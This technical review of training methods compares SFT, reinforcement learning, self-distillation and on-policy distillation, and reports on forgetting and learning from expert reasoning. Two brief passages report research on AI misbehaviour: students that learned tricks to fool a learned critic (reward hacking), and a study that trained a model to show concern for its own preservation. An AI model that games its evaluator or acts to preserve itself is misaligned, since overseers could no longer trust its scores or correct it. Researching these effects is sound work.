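Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that no other policy that is always correct is closer to the student by this measure. The measure is calculated in the opposite direction to their main one. A teacher that always completes the square is also always correct, but its distance from the student is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. Reinforcement learning repeats the small step many times. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal show that it ends at the closest policy that solves the task, under idealized conditions that neural networks meet only roughly.

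The language model tests used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use as the new tasks. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics traces for SFT and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry traces, and only correct traces were kept. Because the outcome depends on training settings, the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping existing abilities. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most steeply in the mathematics runs.

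A much smaller experiment tested the role of distance. A network that had also learned to classify pictures of clothing learned to name any even digit when shown an even handwritten digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so a picture of a 4 had five right answers. Forgetting meant getting worse at classifying clothing. Across SFT and reinforcement learning runs, a single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the network's weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

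This correlation could have another cause, so the most persuasive test is an intervention. For the digit task, one can calculate which set of correct answers is closest to the starting network. SFT on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as that network had shown. Copying itself therefore seems harmless when the copied text is close enough to the starting network.

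Chen and colleagues found a weaker relation in their models, with a correlation of 0.52 between distance and forgetting. After training on MMLU, both small students in the table above had moved less when trained on their own old answers than when trained on the teacher's, yet had forgotten more. The researchers estimated the distances from only 100 examples, but the mismatch still matters for anyone who wants to use KL as a warning sign. *RL's Razor* also does not explain why moving further on one task should disrupt another.

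### Keeping the expert's content in the student's words

A developer may have good expert demonstrations that the student would never have written. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use them without SFT on the expert's text. The method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher copy is given the question and an expert's demonstration, with an instruction to answer in its own way and include its thinking. The student copy writes an answer from the question alone, and training moves its token probabilities towards those the teacher copy gives for the same text.

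SDFT relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On a test of choosing the right software tool and calling it correctly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with the demonstration. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues read fifty traces from the teacher, the copy of the model that sees the demonstration, and found valid reasoning in all of them, so it was not just copying the answer. The teacher's outputs also stayed closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT. They report that models trained with SDFT did better on new tasks than models trained with SFT and forgot substantially less. In one run, an SDFT model learned three skills in turn and kept each of them, whereas the SFT model got worse at each skill once it started on the next.

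It is less clear how much the student learns from the expert. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) tested teacher copies that saw worked solutions to other problems. A student learning algebra did slightly better when its teacher had seen geometry solutions than when it had seen algebra solutions, and one fixed example about 1 + 1 was enough for strong results. In mathematics, the example may mostly prompt the teacher copy to answer in a better way. That can't fully explain tool use, where the demonstration contains the correct call. *iSDFT* (2026) separately objects that SDFT treats the teacher copy as the complete target when it might only indicate the direction in which to improve.

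*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes closest to changing only who wrote the training text. It reports training a student to show concern for animal welfare, or for its own preservation, on texts with matched content written by either the student or a teacher. The student kept more of its accuracy on GPQA's science questions when trained on its own wording, but took on the new trait more strongly when trained on the teacher's. These are traits rather than mathematical methods, but a developer who wants a student to reason differently could face the same tradeoff.

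### When a model's own text does harm

Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer a broad set of chat prompts, then trained the same model on the unedited answers. Its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate they tried, even though training a model on its own answers looks like the safest possible SFT.

Training on a model's own answers should not change it on average, since it already writes them with the same probabilities. Thinking Machines suggests that the model may change anyway because individual batches differ from the average. If a model opens half of its answers with "Sure", a batch of 32 answers will typically contain 13 to 19 that do, and the update pushes the model towards that batch's proportion. After some updates, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the data, so the data has become off-policy. Thinking Machines did not test this explanation separately,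 but it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that fresh answers repaired the damage caused by old ones.

A model's own earlier answers can still be better training data than another model's answers. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, its IFEval score fell from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the training data was chat answers from Qwen3-8B itself, the score fell only to 79%. These answers also preserved the model's chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did.

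Training repeatedly on the same solutions creates a problem that appears only after further training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to competition problems. The first copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 different solutions once each. The third trained on the same 579 problems as the first, equally often, but with a new solution almost every time. All three had the same number of updates. Each copy was then trained further on material unrelated to solving mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on 221 problems from MATH-500.

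| Solutions in the first training | Before further training | After ordinary instruction tuning | After harsher instruction tuning | After training on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| 579, repeated | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| 4,480, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh ones for the 579 problems | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The copies' scores were indistinguishable before the further training. Afterwards, only the copy that had trained repeatedly on the same texts scored lower. The third copy's result rules out the small number of problems as the cause. Traces from gpt-oss-120b gave the same pattern. After the bare-answer stage, the student scored 1.1% if it had trained on repeated traces and 95.4% if it had trained on fresh ones, so in this experiment whether the traces were fresh mattered far more than which model wrote them. The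 loss varied widely between runs, from 12.6 to 61.1 points under the harsher instruction tuning, and a few updates of reasoning training reversed nearly all of it.

This changes how to interpret Ren and colleagues' case for repeating a small set of problems, because they measured their student when that training ended. The two results don't contradict each other, because Sheikh's student already knew how to solve the problems and so had nothing to learn from repetition. A developer who plans more training afterwards would still benefit from collecting several solutions per problem.

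### Teachers from the same base model

Developers now often train separate copies of one base model into specialists by reinforcement learning, then combine the specialists' skills in a single student that starts from the same base. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining these skills, including SFT on the specialists' successful traces and on-policy distillation from the specialists.

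The experiments used four base models with between 1.7B and 8B parameters and two sets of specialists. One set covered mathematics, instruction-following and database queries, and the other covered three tasks that require many actions in a row. Students trained with SFT achieved between 94.7% and 99.0% of the specialists' gains, and those trained with on-policy distillation achieved between 95.9% and 99.3%. On tasks outside the specialists' training, SFT students lost an average of 3.6 points and on-policy students lost 2.5. For the 8B model, on-policy distillation took 15 to 23 times as much computing time for training as SFT, not counting the time spent generating the specialists' traces.

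SFT did this well only after careful tuning. Learning rate alone moved its validation score by up to 11.3 points, and the best rates were about five times higher than for on-policy training of the 8B model. Discarding unsuccessful traces raised its share of the gains by around seven percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 for the on-policy methods. Xie and colleagues then reran four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation, tuning both methods. The advantage shrank in all four, in one case from 34 points to under 3. For three of them, they tuned on the same benchmarks they reported, which inflates the scores somewhat. A badly chosen learning rate may have caused some of the damage that earlier studies blamed on imitation.

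The results change with a larger teacher. Xie and colleagues trained the 1.7B student with 1.7B specialists built on the same base model, and then with 8B specialists.

| Specialists' tasks | Method | Share of gain recovered, 1.7B teachers (%) | Share recovered, 8B teachers (%) | Change on other tasks, 1.7B teachers | Change on other tasks, 8B teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | SFT | 94.7 | 92.5 | −6.3 | −9.2 |
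| Mixed | On-policy | 96.9 | 77.4 | −6.1 | −2.3 |
| Many actions | SFT | 98.3 | 99.3 | −5.4 | −14.8 |
| Many actions | On-policy | 96.8 | 73.3 | −2.1 | −3.3 |

With the 8B teachers, SFT taught the student much more of the task but also reduced its performance on other tasks much more. The larger teachers also had larger gains to pass on, so the shares can be compared between methods but not between teacher sizes. This result fits the distance account well. A specialist trained with reinforcement learning from the student's own base should still write much like the student, and *RL's Razor* had already found that SFT on such outputs does little harm. An 8B model has a different starting point, so copying it probably moves the student further from its own starting point. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result, that self-distillation and SFT hardly differ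 in how well they teach a single task.

### Problems the student never solves

Every method that learns from a student's own correct answers needs the student to produce some. In rejection sampling, the distance $-\ln p$ grows without limit as the success rate $p$ approaches zero, and at zero there are no correct answers to train on. In reinforcement learning with group-based weights, if all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, each receives the group's average reward and so gets a weight of zero. Huang and colleagues save time by dropping such problems from the update. Thinking Machines note that reinforcement learning in general can refine a strategy that sometimes works, but needs a nonzero success rate to begin with.

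Hard problems become scarce in a training set of the student's own correct solutions well before its success rate on them reaches zero. With five attempts per problem, a student that succeeds half the time produces 2.5 correct solutions on average and has a 97% chance of producing at least one. If it succeeds 1% of the time, it produces 0.05 on average and has a 5% chance of at least one. The training set therefore contains, on average, fifty times as many solutions to each easier problem, although the student has more to learn from the harder ones. Raising the number of attempts to 64 increases the chance of at least one correct solution to a hard problem to 47%, but takes nearly thirteen times as much compute.

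To go further, the student needs outside help, such as the right answer in STaR, a demonstration in SDFT, or a teacher's full trace. This help may still fail if the student cannot carry out the missing step itself, as in the divisor example.

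## Experiments with reasoning written by human experts

Training on human-written NuminaMath solutions lowered most of the scores of Ren and colleagues' student model. Human solutions might supply what a student's own attempts lack, since experts can solve problems that the student never solves, but many of the NuminaMath solutions skipped steps. Human solutions might work better as training data if people wrote down everything they thought.

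### Fifty problems, four versions

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tested this with fifty contest problems of AIME difficulty and above. The Nvidia-led team recruited former competitors, now students, professors and engineers, and revised their solutions through four versions:

1. The volunteers explained their thinking in great detail, under instructions not to imitate the style of reasoning models.
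2. Headings now marked the phases of the search, such as "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach".
3. A new section near the start worked through special cases or a much simpler version of the problem.
4. The steps now came in the order in which someone might discover them. People usually write up a solution after finding it, and often state a conclusion before the steps that support it. A model might instead find that angles A and B of a triangle are equal, then that B and C are, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral.

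The student was the base model Qwen2.5-32B, tested on 256 recent contest problems. For comparison, the researchers trained it on fifty correct traces of similar length from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. The last column below gives accuracy when only the most common of the student's 64 answers to each problem counts.

| Training data | Pass@1 (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, but twenty QwQ traces in the prompt | 5.4 | 13.3 |
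| Human solutions, version 1 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human solutions, version 2 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| QwQ traces | 19.3 | 33.6 |

Training on a stronger model's reasoning helped the student here, but training on human solutions did not. The student scored 17.1% with only twenty QwQ traces. The human solutions seem to have been unhelpful rather than seriously harmful, since the student scored about the same after training on them as when it only saw examples in its prompt. There is no score for the student without any examples.

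Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions failed partly because several people wrote them in different styles, and that fifty examples are too few to learn from such a mixture. When they had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct edit the fourth version, the student's score rose to 7.8% with one prompt and 10.0% with another. This fits their explanation, but the editing also replaced human wording with that of a model closely related to the student, and the second prompt more than halved the length of the solutions.

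The headings in the second version may have been the wrong feature of model traces to copy. Deleting the ten most common phrases like "but wait" from QwQ's traces barely changed the result (18.7%), and traces with wrong final answers also worked (21.2%). Du and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its vocabulary or final answer. The fourth version was an attempt to reproduce that structure, but someone who reorders a finished solution already knows how it ends, and may leave out the failed ideas and checks that led to it.

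The training settings favoured QwQ. Du and colleagues chose the learning rate by testing it only on QwQ's traces, then used that rate for all the training data. At rates ten times higher and ten times lower, QwQ's traces produced scores of only 6.5% and 8.5%, not far above the score from human solutions. Xie and colleagues also found that SFT results depend heavily on the learning rate, so some of the gap may come from how the rate was chosen.

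### Two kinds of shortcut

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) explains more specifically what goes wrong. Experts write for human readers and leave out steps that a reader can supply, which Mendes and colleagues call didactic shortcuts. An expert might write "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and give the roots, or use the fact that an angle is acute without proving it. A student that copies the text learns to state results it has not worked out, which is the same imitation gap as in the divisor example.

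A natural remedy is to show the student the expert's solution and ask it for a fuller version. This creates rationalization shortcuts, in which the student distorts its argument to reach an answer it has already seen. In one example from Mendes and colleagues, the model derives a result with an irrational part, then ignores that part to reach the correct answer.

One experiment tested direct imitation on 417 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023, each of which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 32 times. The solutions came from a wiki that contest enthusiasts maintain. After SFT on these solutions, the student did very well on the training problems but did worse on new problems than it had before SFT. SFT on the student's own fuller versions of the solutions led to the same pattern.

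High training scores and poor transfer do not by themselves prove that the student learned shortcuts. Reinforcement learning on the same problems also raised training scores without transferring well, although that student never saw an expert solution. Training repeatedly on a few hundred very hard problems may cause overfitting with any method.

### Rewriting the solution and penalizing jumps

Mendes and colleagues' method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), is designed to remove both kinds of shortcut. It first turns each expert solution into a trace that the student might have written. A frozen copy of the student reads the expert's solution and writes its own, with instructions to derive everything from scratch and never mention the original. The 7B student's traces were about four times as long as the expert solutions.

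When reasoning models can see the solution, they often refer to it and correct themselves less. So for these models, DAIL has the student propose each token without seeing the solution. The copy that can see the solution accepts the token if it gives that token a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise replaces it with one of its own.

The second stage targets rationalization. Another frozen copy receives only the final answer, if there is one, and a list of intermediate results, without the arguments between them. This copy tends to jump from one known result to the next. At each token of the rewritten solution, training moves the student towards the copy with the full solution and away from the copy with only the results:

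$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{full}}) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{results}})\right]$$

Mendes and colleagues call this a contrastive loss and set $\gamma$ to 0.1, so the second term is a mild correction. Suppose the copy with the full solution is equally likely to begin a calculation or to state its result, while the copy with only the results states the result 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the student begins the calculation 56% of the time, compared with 50% without the second term.

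The table shows how the 7B student did after training on the 417 AIME problems. BeyondAIME and IMO-AnswerBench are harder sets of contest problems.

| Test | Pass@1, untrained | Pass@1, DAIL | Pass@128, untrained | Pass@128, reinforcement learning | Pass@128, DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1 | 4.3 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8 | 6.4 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 37.8 |

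DAIL increased the number of problems that the student could solve at least once in 128 attempts, but it did not make a single attempt more reliable. The largest gain was on AIME, where the student solved seven more of the sixty problems. A developer would still need a way to pick the right answer out of the 128 attempts, or would need to train the student further so that correct answers become more common.

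Most of the benefit may come from the first term of the loss. On BeyondAIME, training with that term alone raised pass@128 from 41% to 44%, and adding the contrastive term raised it by two more points, or two problems. But when Mendes and colleagues trained the student towards the copy with only the results, its score fell to 38.1%. This is more direct evidence that learning to jump between results is harmful.

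DAIL can also use problems that no program can grade. Mendes and colleagues trained reasoning models with 8B and 14B parameters on 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. To save computation, they used only the first 256 tokens of each rewritten proof. The trained models matched the original models' pass@128 with about half as many tokens, in tests that capped reasoning at 4,096 tokens.

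Weaker students gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still solved 24% of BeyondAIME problems within 128 attempts, and its pass@1 fell from 0.64% to 0.47%. Outside mathematics, training the 7B student on 1,529 examples from HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, left its overall score unchanged at 0.16.

Traces from a stronger model were about as useful for training as expert solutions. Mendes and colleagues compared DAIL with SFT on traces from a 235B Qwen model, using the same number of tokens per example. DAIL led 18% to 15% at pass@128 when answers could use 512 tokens, but SFT on the Qwen traces led 55% to 49% when they could use 4,096. Expert solutions are therefore most valuable when no available model can solve the problem.

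*Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that students trained on raw human solutions did much worse than students trained on reasoning they had written themselves with part of a human solution in view. The gap remained after reinforcement learning.

### Giving the student part of the solution

An expert's solution can also serve as a hint during reinforcement learning. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a problem about number bases. The student must find every base $b$ above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97, and add those bases up. The reference solution turns the two numbers into $b+7$ and $9b+7$, then observes that

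$$9b+7 = 9(b+7) - 56$$

so $b+7$ must divide 56. The possible bases are 21 and 49, and the answer is 70. If the student's attempts all fail, a hint to write $9b+7$ as a multiple of $b+7$ plus a remainder might let some succeed without revealing the answer. The student must eventually solve such problems without a hint.

*KnowRL* (2026) distinguishes hints that reveal the first part of a solution, of fixed or adjustable length, from hints that state a general principle. With either kind, the student may learn to succeed only with help. Mendes and colleagues tested a method that gives general hints on problems the student cannot solve. On all three tests in the table above, the method had a lower pass@128 than ordinary reinforcement learning, and they suspect the student had come to rely on the hints.

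*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this mismatch. The student writes solutions with a hint, but the training objective corrects for the difference between the prompts with and without the hint. Average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 3.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Partial solutions can help with SFT too. In *Beyond Templates*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) have a small student try to finish a problem from successive points in an expert trace. They cut the trace where the student's success rate drops sharply and let the student write the rest, keeping the combined solution only if it reaches the right answer. With QwQ as the expert, training on whole traces lowered a 1.5B student's average on seven benchmarks from 44.4% to 33.7%, while training on the combined solutions left it almost unchanged at 44.6%.

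### Replacing one wrong step

*InT* (Yang, Bai et al., 2026) starts from the student's own failed attempt at a problem. The student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compares the attempt with a reference solution, identifies the first wrong step and writes one step to replace it. A model can often make this comparison even when it cannot solve the problem alone. The researchers discard any replacement that contains the final answer.

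The experiment used 334 olympiad-level problems that the student had failed 128 times each. The student then made 32 more attempts at each problem from different starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 40 | 0.10 |
| Just before the wrong step | 31 | 0.07 |
| Just after the wrong step | 29 | 0.07 |
| After a replacement written without the reference | 47 | 0.17 |
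| After a replacement written with the reference | 80 | 1.56 |

Restarting from just before the mistake did not help, so the student seems to have needed a new idea rather than another try. It found one more often with the reference solution than without it. However, these results do not show that the student correctly located its mistakes, because a replacement step could help by bringing in an idea from the reference even if the original step was sound.

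Yang and colleagues then trained the student on its original attempt up to the mistake, followed by the replacement, but left out the rest of the solution. This student found at least one correct answer to 202 of 235 problems, compared with 111 for a student that also trained on the rest of the solution. The student had written that extra text itself and it was correct, so errors or an unfamiliar style can't easily explain the worse result. Yang and colleagues suspect that copying a complete solution discourages the student from exploring others.

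After reinforcement learning, the student scored nearly 14 percentage points higher than the original model on forty selected problems from IMO-AnswerBench. Even before that stage, it had higher pass@k scores than students trained on the reference solutions, on DeepSeek-R1's traces or on complete rewrites of failed attempts. Among the training texts, the original model assigned the highest probability to the corrected attempts and the lowest to the reference solutions. But Gemini wrote some of the reference solutions, so human authorship alone does not explain their low probability.

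Yang and colleagues also report that replacement steps outperform hints, solving 18 of 176 problems compared with 11. Using both solved 25. The comparison between the two is biased toward replacement steps, because sixteen attempts with hints had already failed on each of the 176 problems.

### Rewarding resemblance to the expert

Instead of making the student reproduce the expert's text, developers can reward it for producing something similar. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, divide an expert solution into steps. The student sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, thinks in its own words, and then writes the next step. The reward compares only that step with the expert's:

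$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

$T$ is the combined length of the two steps, and $M$ is the length of the passages that match in order. The student's thinking earns no reward or penalty, so the student can fill in a didactic shortcut in any way. The student also receives feedback on problems it never answers correctly.

Similarity is a crude measure of correctness. If the expert wrote "x = 3" and the program compares characters, a student that writes the wrong answer "x = 5" scores 0.8, while one that writes the equivalent "3 = x" scores 0.6. The measure works best when the expert's wording is predictable. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs solutions that divide cleanly into steps and a student that can already produce sensible ones.

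They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 hard problems and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on the full traces | 16.6 |
| SFT on the final solutions | 16.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 24.5 |
| Similarity reward for the whole solution at once | 25.9 |
| Similarity reward for each step | 27.6 |
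| Similarity reward for each step, then reinforcement learning on final answers | 28.3 |

SFT on the expert solutions lowered the student's score, but using the same solutions as a target for each step raised it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote these solutions in numbered steps, so it is uncertain whether the method would work as well with human writing, which is less regular.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the fixed measure of similarity with a critic that learns. The critic receives an expert's answer and the student's answer to the same question, and is rewarded for identifying the expert's. The student is rewarded when the critic picks its answer instead. One model plays both roles. The demonstrations contain only answers, so the student develops its own reasoning.

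The critic can also declare a tie. In the mathematics experiments, it received a reward of 0.55 for a tie and 1 for a correct choice, so it should choose only when it is more than 55% sure. Without the tie option, a critic facing a student as good as the expert would have to guess at random, and the student would learn from those guesses.

Training with the critic worked well on tasks where the researchers could check the results. On DeepMath, a broad set of mathematics problems, a 7B student scored 44.2% before training, 42.3% after SFT on the answers and 57.5% after training with the critic. Reinforcement learning with a program that marked the answers reached 66.2%. On Countdown, with demonstrations from GPT-5, a 1.5B student scored 40.7% after SFT, 54.4% with the critic and 57.7% with a program that marked the answers.

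Another approach rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable. In Cai and colleagues' Countdown test, this raised the score only from 2.0% to 2.2%, perhaps because the untrained student's probabilities carried too little information. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had more success using a related idea to learn from programs such as game engines, which choose excellent moves without explaining them. The student proposes several explanations for each move and keeps those that help it predict the move. In larger card-game-like settings with hidden information, its play came five times closer to the expert program's than that of the best competing method of repeated self-training.

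Only Cai and colleagues' poetry experiment used human demonstrations on a task with no correct answer. The experts were published poets, and GPT-5 judged whether the student's poem was better than theirs. A 7B student won 1.2% of these comparisons before training, 5.9% after SFT and 25.0% after training with the critic. However, the rewards oscillated during training, and the critic's preferences could change greatly between stages. In the mathematics experiments, students sometimes cycled through tricks that fooled the critic until the researchers also trained the critic on old answers. Tricks are harder to distinguish from improvements in poetry because the final judge is another model.

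## Experiments in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts

A teacher model assigns a probability to every token of any text it processes, including text the student wrote. If developers can read these probabilities, they can give the student much finer feedback than a critic that compares the student's poem with a published one and gives a single verdict on the whole poem. On-policy distillation uses the probabilities as rewards. It often raises scores quickly and with little compute, but in some experiments the student learned nothing from a stronger teacher or ended up worse than before.

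### Scoring one trace

Training repeats four steps:

1. The student writes a trace for a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the trace, and a program records the probability it gives to each token the student wrote.
3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability for each token from the teacher's. The difference is that token's reward.
4. An update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

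The reward for token $y_t$ is therefore

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. The teacher writes nothing and can score a whole trace in one pass, so its part of the work is cheap. Averaged over the tokens the student might have chosen, the reward is the negative of the reverse KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

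The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, swaps the two models, so it averages over the teacher's choices. SFT on a teacher's traces reduces the forward KL. Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible.

| Teacher's probabilities | Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 99%, B 1% | A 50%, B 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| A 50%, B 50% | A 99%, B 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

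In the top row, the student scores $\ln(0.99/0.50) = +0.68$ when it writes A and $\ln(0.01/0.50) = -3.91$ when it writes B, for an average of −1.61. The reverse KL is large because the student often writes B, which the teacher almost never does. In the bottom row, the student neglects one of the teacher's two options, which the forward KL penalizes much more than the reverse KL does. A small student that can learn only one of a teacher's methods therefore does better under the reverse KL, which penalizes it less for using only that method.

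The drawback is that the student gets no score for tokens it never writes. Thinking Machines points out that SFT can make new tokens likely, whereas training on the reverse KL selects among tokens the student already sometimes writes. Its reasoning experiments therefore start with SFT.

The reward also has no lower limit. If the student writes a token 10% of the time and the teacher assigns it a probability of one in a billion, the reward is −18.4. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, blame such outliers for unstable training. They kept the reverse KL for tokens that were plausible under the teacher and used a forward KL, computed over the teacher's most likely tokens, for the others. A 1.5B student's average on three mathematics contests rose from 41.3% to 49.9%, compared with 46.8% for the reverse KL alone. With only the forward KL, the average fell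 to 1.4%, and they attribute this to leaving out the rest of the vocabulary.

### How far the method resembles DAgger

On-policy distillation resembles DAgger, applied to text, in that an expert gives feedback on situations the student itself gets into. But DAgger's expert names the action it would have taken, while the usual form of on-policy distillation only scores the token the student chose. DAgger also keeps all its old labels for training, whereas on-policy distillation normally uses each trace for one update.

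A more important difference is that DAgger's expert is supposed to give a good action from wherever the student has ended up, while a teacher model's probabilities describe how the text is likely to continue. After a mistake, the likely continuation may build on the mistake.

Thinking Machines gives an example with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly on its own, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the misguided phrases, so the student was penalized where its reasoning went wrong. But the teacher did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. DAgger's expert would have supplied the right answer even at that point.

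Each token's reward also ignores what happens later in the trace. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards for early tokens that took later disagreement with the teacher into account. These never beat the ordinary method, and some settings did much worse, perhaps because hundreds of later tokens added too much noise.

### Gains and their cost

In the best-known comparison, from the 2025 technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a student was first trained to imitate a teacher's traces and then trained further in one of two ways. Thinking Machines reproduces the report's figures.

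| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Copying, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the computing time. That figure presumably leaves out the computing time needed to train the teacher, so the saving is larger for a developer who already has one.

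Thinking Machines obtained a similar result with Qwen3-8B-Base. The student reached 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on answers to 400,000 prompts, then 70% after about 150 updates of on-policy distillation. By extrapolation, SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. On-policy distillation used about one-ninth as much compute as SFT if the teacher's traces already existed, and about one-thirtieth as much if the teacher had to write them. These ratios depend on the extrapolation, and Xie and colleagues found in their reruns that careful tuning can remove much of SFT's disadvantage.

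The method can also repair damage from earlier training. In Thinking Machines' experiment with company documents, training Qwen3-8B on the mixture that included chat answers raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 79%. Further training with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on chat prompts brought IFEval back up to 83%, while the document score rose to 41%. Because the teacher had almost no knowledge of the company, it could restore the old behaviour but could not have supplied that knowledge.

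*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tests skills and facts separately in a synthetic experiment. Four students learned to carry out a procedure, and their accuracy on the training prompts rose from near zero to above 95%. When the answers depended on facts the students lacked, accuracy never exceeded about 30%. The teacher gave the right digits high probability, while the students spread their probability over candidates they could not tell apart, much like the student in the divisor example.

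Several recent model releases used on-policy distillation. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, and Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, cite the reports on DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 as well. Such reports are weak evidence about the method because companies seldom train the same model another way for comparison. A gain after on-policy distillation could have come from the teacher, the prompts or more training.

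Zhao, Fu and colleagues, who include researchers at Nvidia, made such a comparison for Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-2. When they repeated its distillation stage on mathematics, the student's average on four contests rose from 67.1% to 74.1%, almost level with its teacher's 74.4%. But the student did equally well when the teacher scored a fixed set of attempts that the student had written before this stage, so continually sampling new attempts added nothing.

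### What transfers to other problems and subjects

Students seem to pick up a teacher's general way of working more than its answers to particular problems. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, scored by a teacher that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. The student's AIME score roughly matched the teacher's.

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, varied the difficulty of the training problems. They compared students trained on 25,000 problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts, 25,000 that it had failed in all four, and 25,000 chosen at random. The students scored nearly the same. This is an advantage over SFT on correct traces, which could not have used the problems the teacher failed.

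Students trained on English mathematics problems improved on Chinese problems, on long problems made by joining several short ones, and on programming. The gains were much larger when teacher and student came from the same base model. These students came close to their teacher's programming score whether they trained on programming or mathematics, while students of unrelated teachers did clearly better when they trained on programming. One 7B student learned less from a stronger, unrelated 14B teacher than from a weaker 7B teacher that shared its base model. The unrelated teachers in these comparisons were also larger than the related ones, so size may explain part of the difference.

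The teacher's weaknesses transfer to the student along with its strengths. JustRL-1.5B is a mathematics specialist that is worse at science than the 1.5B student it was teaching. Training with this teacher, even on mathematics prompts alone, pushed the student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, below its starting point. Training on the student's own traces therefore does not always prevent the kind of loss in untrained subjects that Huan and colleagues found after SFT.

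This makes it hard to combine specialist teachers by giving each one the prompts in its own subject. In one experiment, Li, Kong and colleagues assigned mathematics to an unrelated 14B teacher, and science and instruction-following to a related 7B teacher that was also excellent at mathematics. Increasing the share of mathematics prompts lowered the student's mathematics scores because it reduced the related teacher's influence.

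### When a stronger teacher does not help

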